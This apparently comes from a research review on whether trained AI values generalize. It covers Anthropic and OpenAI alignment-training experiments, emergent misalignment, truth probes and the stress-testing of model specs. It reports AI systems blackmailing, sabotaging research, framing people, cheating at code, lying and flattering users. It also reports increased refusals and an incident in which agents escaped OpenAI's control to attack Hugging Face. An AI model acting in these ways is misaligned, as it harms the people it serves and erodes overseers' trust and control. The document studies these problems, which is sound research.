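The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. They generated scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused the unethical option. The average rate of misaligned actions across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

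Then they changed how the assistant refused. They instructed the model to admit uncertainty about what was right, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people while it generated the responses, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still refused in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. Training on these transcripts cut misaligned actions to about 3%.

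The difference may arise because behaviour alone underdetermines values. A refusal to sabotage a rival AI system, for example, fits many rules, including "never deceive people" and "never change another system's files". An explanation of the refusal favours some of these rules over others, so it gives more information about values. But the new transcripts probably also expressed more honesty and more deference to people, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

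### Learning to act from giving advice

These training scenarios still closely resembled the tests, so Kutasov and colleagues made another dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid says that attacks are moving faster than staff can respond. Staff must approve any defensive step that could affect more than 10% of the network, and the architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number. It suggests automating the steps that are easy to reverse and keeping people in charge of those that could seriously disrupt service. It also asks why an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers.

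| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

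Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger made up of situations similar to the tests. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations similar to the tests can reduce misbehaviour in the tests without reducing it much elsewhere, which makes the tests less useful for detecting problems.

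The last row shows that training on advice had little effect without the rewriting step. In that step, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the switch from acting to advising.

The advice data were also less independent of the tests than they appear. The researchers generated the dilemmas starting from a summary of the problem they wanted to fix, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The result on the broader assessment is evidence of wider transfer, but it doesn't show that the method would prevent a failure nobody had thought of.

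In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This supports their view that what a model has learned about how AI characters behave affects what it does in unfamiliar situations.

### Changing a twentieth of the training data

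Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used rewards to test a similar idea in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, from law to creative writing. Each conversation came with a *rubric*, a list of what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid.

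In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. That would require new firmware. The rubric favours the least risky plan that could work. If the plan changes the firmware, it should cover only a few robots and include a way to abort and a plain statement that some risk remains.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. For one, they used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations about the traits. They compared the two models on 53 evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, all designed independently of the trait dataset. They also trained a version whose 5% consisted only of health conversations.

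| Training and testing | Evaluations improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, tested on 53 evaluations | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only, tested on 19 non-health evaluations | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

The counts of significant results allow for the number of evaluations, since a few out of 53 would look significant by chance.

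The version trained only on health conversations is the clearest evidence of transfer. Training on conversations about symptoms and treatments made the model less deceptive in its reasoning and less likely to cheat at programming. Its score on a test of cheating in impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher means less cheating. In the other direction, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health evaluations.

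Another experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the standard used to judge the responses and not only on exposure to difficult conversations, just as the gains from Anthropic's advice data depended on rewriting the answers.

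### How much of the gain is better judgment

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model with trait training refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard training. In everyday chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on questions that both had answered. The model with trait training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points. But seven of the 20 measured traits it had been trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points, and on three of the four tests of scheming and deception, the difference was about 1 point or less. Refusing may well be the right response in such tests, but these figures suggest that the model often avoided deception by declining a task and seldom by doing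 it more honestly.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. That implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, most of which were presumably more artificial. The comparison is rough because the evaluations measure different things on different scales, but it is a reason to expect smaller gains in ordinary use than the overall average suggests.

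The model with trait training also scored 7 points higher on a software engineering test and 5 points higher on graduate-level science questions, so part of its advantage may come from greater ability rather than better values.

Broad transfer would be easier to explain if good behaviour were a single property that a model has more or less of. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a property by comparing the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.11, which is weak but more than chance would produce. A model that does well on one evaluation may do badly on another, so training one good trait may not improve the others.

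### Which values change together

Both companies trained models on several good qualities at once. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how this affected other values. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary warnings. They compared the effects of training on 49 of these, using four openly available models and two training methods.

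The researchers tested the models in 11,188 situations in which two values call for different actions. In one, a gardener wants a yes-or-no answer about pruning roses before a frost, and one possible action is to answer with full confidence. A language model scored how well each response fitted a given value, and the researchers averaged these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their *generalization score*, G, measures how training on one value affects another. If the average score for the second value is a before training and a′ afterwards, then

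- G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same. This is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved.
- G = (a′ − a)/a if the score fell. This is the share of the original score that the training removed, with a minus sign.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on honesty. If training it to be concise raises this to 0.7, G is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If the training lowers it to 0.45, G is −0.15/0.6, or −0.25.

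Training on one value also had substantial effects on others. With one of the models and one of the methods, the average G was 0.33 for the trained value, and the average effect on other values was 0.18, ignoring sign. In the worst case, training on one value cut the model's original score on another by 79%.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict G before any of this training. One method used a program that turns the written definition of each value into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The other used the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each value, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for responses that followed it and for responses that opposed it. In both cases, they measured the similarity of two values by how closely their lists of numbers pointed in the same direction.

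Similarity of definitions correlated only 0.05 with G, while the best activation-based methods reached 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but the effects of training are not. For example, training for honesty may change tact more than training for tact changes honesty.

Training a model on two values can change its behaviour in similar ways even when the values' definitions differ. For example, rules against preaching and padding have different subjects, but both probably make a model's replies shorter and more direct. Activations reflect the behaviour that goes with each value, so comparing them can reveal such overlaps. Consistent with this explanation, comparing the text of example responses worked much better than comparing definitions, though not as well as comparing activations.

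A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. But the result suggests that choosing training values from a written list is risky, because training a model on one value may have little effect on another that sounds similar. It also fits the Deep Value Benchmark, in which models often followed superficial features of the examples instead of the values behind them.

### When bad behaviour spreads

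Training on good traits can have bad side effects. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to be warmer became more likely to flatter users and made substantially more errors.

A more dramatic example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers discovered it in 2025 by training models to write code with security flaws. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

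The implied reason for the behaviour matters here too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that when the original researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This framing did not imply that the model should harm the user.

The same paper identifies a pattern of activations, present before fine-tuning, that seems to represent a badly behaved character. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training made the model misbehave. This is good evidence that narrow training can change behaviour broadly by activating something the model learned in pretraining.

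The effect varies widely between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this variation as still contested. It also cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate, so figures such as 40.7% are less precise than they look.

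Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether trait training helps prevent bad behaviour learned in one domain from spreading to others. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and then measured their behaviour outside medicine. Across three evaluations, scores fell by an average of 0.36 for a model without trait training and 0.10 for a model with it. But the model without trait training had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

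### Values that later training erodes

Good behaviour also has to persist through later training. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of programming. The table shows the copies' scores on 30 English questions about animals.

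| Model | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 60.2% |
| After helpfulness training | 35.7% |
| After programming training | 65.2% |

The drop after helpfulness training was significant, but the rise after programming training was not. In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are damaging the land. The helpfulness-trained model recommended killing some and fencing out the rest, gave a cost per animal, and scored 0%. The programming-trained model also recommended killing as perhaps the quickest option, but it discussed humane methods, fertility control and adoption, and scored 100%.

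Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both affect how a model gives opinions and advice. A simpler explanation may be that the model became worse in general, since its score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training. The helpfulness data had known quality problems, and a single language model graded every answer. With reinforcement learning, scores fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after programming training, but the two versions used different reward models.

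Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while the later training on helpfulness or programming was not meant to reinforce compassion for animals. Together, the results suggest that developers should measure a value again after every stage of training, even a stage that seems unrelated to it.

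### Evidence from a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and announced stricter alignment requirements. The attack shows that AI agents can behave dangerously outside fictional scenarios. It does not show whether good behaviour failed to transfer from training, because nobody has established which parts of the training contributed, and there was no otherwise identical model with different training to compare. The remedies planned in OpenAI's technical report include changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning, but this does not prove that either caused the attack.

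### Difficult training cases and agreed answers

The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI tested transfer between different situations more than transfer from easy cases to hard ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues deliberately generated conversations with competing values, conflicting interests or uncertain facts, and Anthropic's advice data consisted of ethical dilemmas. Neither group compared this training with training on simple, uncontroversial cases alone, so their results don't show that easy cases would have been enough.

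In one respect, the advice experiment went from hard cases to easy ones. Experts could reasonably disagree about how much of a power grid's defence to automate, but hardly anyone thinks an AI system should blackmail an engineer. The blackmail test is still hard in that it is unfamiliar and high-stakes.

Some of Anthropic's fictional stories come closer to easy training data. Many show an AI character handling ordinary but challenging conversations, setting boundaries and coping with criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and the model had also learned from documents about the constitution.

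All of these experiments needed a standard of good behaviour set in advance. OpenAI used rubrics, Claude rewrote Anthropic's training answers to fit the constitution, and language models scored the responses in the studies of single values and animal compassion. A high score therefore means that a model's responses meet the grader's standard. This is a minor concern when the question is whether to commit blackmail, but it is more serious in the case of the wild horses, because people disagree about how much animals' interests should count and the scoring favours one view.

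Before Kutasov and colleagues added ethical reasoning to the refusals, they also tried selecting training transcripts with the reward model they were using to train Claude. This worked even less well than checking whether the assistant had refused, which had cut misaligned actions only to 15%. They think that neither the reward model nor Claude itself was a good judge of how to behave in these situations. Rewriting answers to fit the constitution worked much better, but people first had to decide what the constitution should say. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise treat the choice of values for advanced AI as a question for public deliberation that their experiments cannot settle.

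## Whether success on questions with known answers carries over to values

Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy science questions answered hard ones almost as well as models trained on hard ones. It is tempting to infer that a model trained on easy value judgments will also judge hard cases well. For that to follow, three things must be true of values:

- The hard question has a right answer.
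- The model already represents that answer, or enough to work it out.
- Training on easy questions gets the model to use this representation, and not a rival that gives the same easy answers.

College physics does well on all three. Its questions have right answers, the pretraining text explains the physics, and what a physicist would say, which is the main thing a model might learn instead of the truth, almost always matches the truth. Values may fail on any of the three. Philosophers disagree about whether values have a unique extrapolation. Experiments on language models won't settle that, but they can show something about what models represent and which representation training on easy cases selects.

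### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

A model trained on human labels might learn to say what is true, or to say what a human judge would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difference with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for its owner to follow. The system picks its actions by predicting what a camera will show. Some actions would leave the camera showing a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so the owner would like to ask it what really happened.

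She therefore trains a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that uses those calculations to answer questions. She can label only simple scenes, in which a weak AI runs the machinery and she understands everything that happens. At least two reporters would fit her labels. A *direct translator* puts the relevant facts from the system's calculations into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. The two agree whenever that person would be right. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

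Christiano and colleagues think training might well produce the direct translator, since the system already understands the scene and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and the labels don't rule out the human simulator. Mistaken labels favour it. If the owner gets 10 of 1,000 training questions wrong in a predictable way, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990. This is a good reason to train only on easy questions, but even with perfect labels, the two fit the data equally well.

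Changing the training objective to break the tie is harder than it looks. One idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations consistent with the video. Its answers would vary widely but reveal nothing about the diamond.

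The human simulator has an obvious counterpart in a model that learns from easy moral judgments but reports what most people would call wrong rather than what is wrong. The direct translator's counterpart is less clear. Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But if right and wrong depend on what people would think after learning the facts and reflecting, then the ideal reporter is itself a kind of human simulator, and the danger is that training teaches the model to simulate the wrong person, such as a hurried rater who has misunderstood the case.

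### Reading the truth from models that give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on easy questions can pick out the truth when a rival answer is available. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when checking addition with Bob in the prompt, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

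The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's questions alone. On those questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. On Bob's questions, the two answers differ.

Each probe's score is its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking scores 0. After training on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, the best type of probe scored 0.79 on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers set the floor at 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's correct answers set the ceiling at 0.87. By a measure much like Supervision Gap Recovered, the best type of probe closed 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without the jump from easy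 to hard questions, it closed 89%.

These numbers are encouraging because the probes mostly followed the truth even though their labels didn't require it. But success varied by task, with the best type of probe closing 92% of the gap for judging whether reviews were positive and only 40% for science questions. The fine-tuning had also taught every model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, so the models certainly had the knowledge the probes were meant to find. And the alternative the probes could have followed was the model's own output, which is not quite the same as a human judge's belief.

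The result also depended on which layer of the network the researchers probed. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on its training questions as it does at any layer. Applying that rule doesn't require knowing the answers to Bob's questions. But they proposed it partly because they had seen which layers did well on those questions, and someone who couldn't grade the hard cases would have had less reason to choose it.

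Two of their probing methods need almost no labels, so the researchers could also fit them to all the questions, including the hard ones. This made both methods worse, and one closed only 15% of the gap, down from 54%.

A later experiment shows how badly a probe can do when the truth matches another possible target throughout its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model sees a secret digit, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite digit. With allies, the truth and the answer the game calls for are always the same. One model learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe of that model's final layer, trained on conversations with allies, scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it had the truth almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

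The information was therefore in the model, but training on the ally conversations wasn't enough to find it. In another model, Jayabahu found two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The game is very simple, and because the prompt states the secret digit, the successful probes may only have read a stored copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. Still, the remedy was to add correct labels from cases where the truth and its rival differ, and people don't have those labels for hard value judgments.

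### Whether models represent ethics the way they represent facts

If models represented moral truths the same way as factual ones, success with facts would be better evidence about values. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. One ethical statement was "I told the jury the correct information", which counts as true because people generally recognise the behaviour as right. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four.

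This suggests that the model represents accepted facts and accepted moral judgments in a partly shared way. But nearly everybody agrees with the ethical statements tested, so the shared element could be either truth or general acceptance. Ying and colleagues collected cases in which truth and acceptance differed in another way, because the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on other types of statement scored about 0.55 at detecting these cases, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every type, so the remedy was again to add labels from the cases where the other probes had failed.

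Models may represent what people believe separately from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the activation pattern that separates what people of a past era believed from what they rejected is almost unrelated to the pattern for truth. This makes it possible in principle to tell truth from common belief inside a model, but it also means that a model may already contain much of what a human simulator needs.

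*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels and probes trained on very easy labels, such as whether one number is larger than another. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Adding a note that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points.

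Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims. If a method were equally confident about both, the mathematics would account for about half of the variation in its scores. The mathematics accounted for less than 60% with every method that lacked labels for these questions. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic, but the result shows that these methods can confidently answer a question that may have no answer, and the user could not tell from the score that this had happened.

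### Moral judgments without human labels

The best evidence for carry-over comes from a method that dispenses with human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together. The score of a set of labels is

α × (the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives each label after seeing all the others) − (the number of contradictions)

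where α sets the balance between the two parts. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

Wen and colleagues' method reached 80% accuracy at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, while people reached 60%. A model can therefore do better than the people who would otherwise have labelled its training data. But the method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

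Moral concepts appear to be prominent enough. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the algorithm to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or beating models fine-tuned on human labels. On ETHICS, a set of short scenarios grouped by moral theory, the algorithm's labels were less accurate than models fine-tuned on human labels, but fine-tuning on the algorithm's labels closed the gap on most tasks.

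The gains were largest for commonsense morality, where a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score rose from 67% to 96% on scenarios such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. The gains were smallest for utilitarian judgments, where the same model's score rose from 49% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues think these are harder because they involve weighing consequences for different people. If so, that is a bad sign for hard cases, since most of them require trade-offs. But their example of a utilitarian question is just which of two descriptions of an afternoon with a little brother is more pleasant, so the low scores may have more to do with how similar the options are in pleasantness.

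Evidence also suggests that models recognise what matters in real dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis should consider, as professional philosophers had done for 100 dilemmas. Lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. When the same models analysed the dilemmas instead, they scored only 68% to 72% against the philosophers' lists, so much of their apparent weakness came from how researchers had posed the task.

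However, a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the points, which suggests that listing many sensible considerations is enough to do well. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is different from organising them into a reasonable judgment. In the earlier example, every candidate value function gave weight to both happiness and autonomy, but the functions differed in how much of one to give up for the other.

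### What a high moral score measures

These moral tests measure agreement with human labels, mostly on cases that people could judge. ETHICS excludes ambiguous scenarios and keeps those on which, for example, four out of five raters agreed. A perfect human simulator would score 100% on such a test, and so would a model that knew the moral truth, as long as the majority was always right.

Removing human labels from training does not remove this ambiguity. Wen's algorithm looks for a single coherent concept that explains all the labels, and "what most people would say" is a coherent concept, probably a very prominent one in a model trained on text by millions of people. Alizadeh and colleagues' results are good evidence that pretrained models contain ordinary moral judgments, but they can't show whether the models would improve on ordinary judgment where it fails. Blog posts are different because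 each has a known author, so we can check whether the crowd was wrong.

Even the definition of an error can be unclear. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by asking whether various groups have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An answer that people from North Korea are not entitled to a fair hearing counts as biased, although it may describe how courts treat them. Every model made fewer errors when the statements said that people *should* have the right. The algorithm reduced the overall failure rate from about 12% for the pretrained models to 4.1%, but some of that improvement may have come from settling on one reading of the question.

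### Better arguments without better judgments

Researchers who lack trusted verdicts could instead reward a model for arguing well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this with a small Gemma model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given moral theory, then judged them in pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to favour the arguments that won.

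The table compares the model's performance before and after training, on tests that used other material.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

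The model became more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and giving fewer reasons introduced by "because". But its judgments became no more independent of the person asking, and it did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may use the most readily available premise, which is the one the user supplied.

The experiment used one small model and trained each version only once, so it doesn't show that rewarding good arguments always fails. But it is a reason for caution about using coherence as a substitute for correctness, which Wen's algorithm also does in its own way. The judging also had a familiar weakness on close cases. On a separate set of human-rated arguments, the model's settled preferences matched people's 93.3% of the time when one argument was clearly better, but only 55.0% of the time when the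 two were close. Close comparisons may have no right answer, but if they do, the reward carried little information about which argument was better.

### When written guidelines conflict

AI companies write guidelines for how their models should behave, and most requests don't bring those guidelines into conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

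The researchers gave these requests to 12 leading models of the time, from four companies, and scored each response from 0 (strongly opposed to a value) to 6 (strongly in favour). On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed meaningfully. On more than 70,000, some models favoured the value and others opposed it. But all 12 were more likely to refuse requests that involved a risk of child grooming, where the right answer is not in dispute.

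One would expect this if training settles the easy cases and leaves the trade-offs to each model's inductive bias. It isn't a clean test, because the companies used different data and guidelines, and Claude models did most of the scoring. But models from the same company also diverged. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published guidelines, and all five broke a guideline 5 to 13 times as often on requests where responses varied widely. Some of the guidelines conflicted directly, such as those to assume that users mean well and to withhold information that could be dangerous.

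More careful judges wouldn't necessarily solve this. Three models that checked the responses against the guidelines agreed only moderately about which ones complied (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they often interpreted the same rule differently. When one response pushed back on a user's request, one model accepted it as conscientious, while another objected that the user had only asked for a text edit. Training on more examples of compliance would not help unless somebody first decided which interpretation was right.

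### When nobody can grade the real task

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) raises a more general objection. It distinguishes the *true task*, which people want a model to do, from a *training proxy*, a related task that is easier to grade. For example, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If nobody can grade the true task, nobody can directly measure whether skill at the proxy carries over to it. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model could predict their results perfectly and still be no use for the true task.

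Even if the objection is right, success on the proxy may carry over to values, but that success can't confirm that it does. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address this. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict it without a final test, and the mixed results on easy-to-hard generalization suggest that researchers are far from this. The other is to make the true task gradable, for example by breaking it into smaller questions that people can judge. This can help even if some of the smaller questions are still hard to judge, as long as each is easier than the original.

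They also suggest practising on tasks that experts can grade and non-experts can't, or on finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. Both work less well for values. Philosophers may be better than other people at spotting considerations, but their verdicts don't settle moral questions the way a chemist's measurement settles a question in chemistry. For a moral version of the research test, researchers might train a model only on texts from before women's suffrage and see whether it extends the principles of the time to women. If it did, that would be strong evidence that the model could anticipate moral change, but it would be evidence of good moral judgment only for people who already accept that the change was right.

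### The evidence for each sense of "hard"

The experiments on science, mathematics and quirky models are direct evidence about cases that are difficult to check, provided that somebody can eventually check the answer. This evidence matters for values because many hard decisions depend partly on facts. For example, a model that generalized well could improve a worker's retirement plan by estimating her future medical bills better than she can. But accurate estimates don't show that the model will judge well how much she should sacrifice now for comfort at seventy.

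Success on questions with known answers is indirect evidence about how a model will apply learned values to unfamiliar cases. Probes that work across several types of statement are encouraging, but models failed planning problems when the wording changed, which is discouraging. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI provide more direct evidence, although their training was not limited to easy cases.

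The evidence about high-stakes cases is also indirect, and there is less of it. Nothing is at stake in a school science question, and the blackmail tests used fictional stakes. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would train a language model in situations where it can gain something by breaking a rule, then raise the potential gain beyond anything in training and measure how often it breaks the rule. In the paper's mathematical model, a simple policy that responds to the size of the gain becomes more likely to break the rule as the gain rises, so good conduct at low stakes would not guarantee good conduct at high stakes. Nobody has yet reported running the experiment on a language model.

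None of these experiments is evidence that a model will judge contested cases well. A model could set out both sides of the dispute over discounting future people's welfare, but researchers could not score its choice of discount rate without first settling the dispute themselves.
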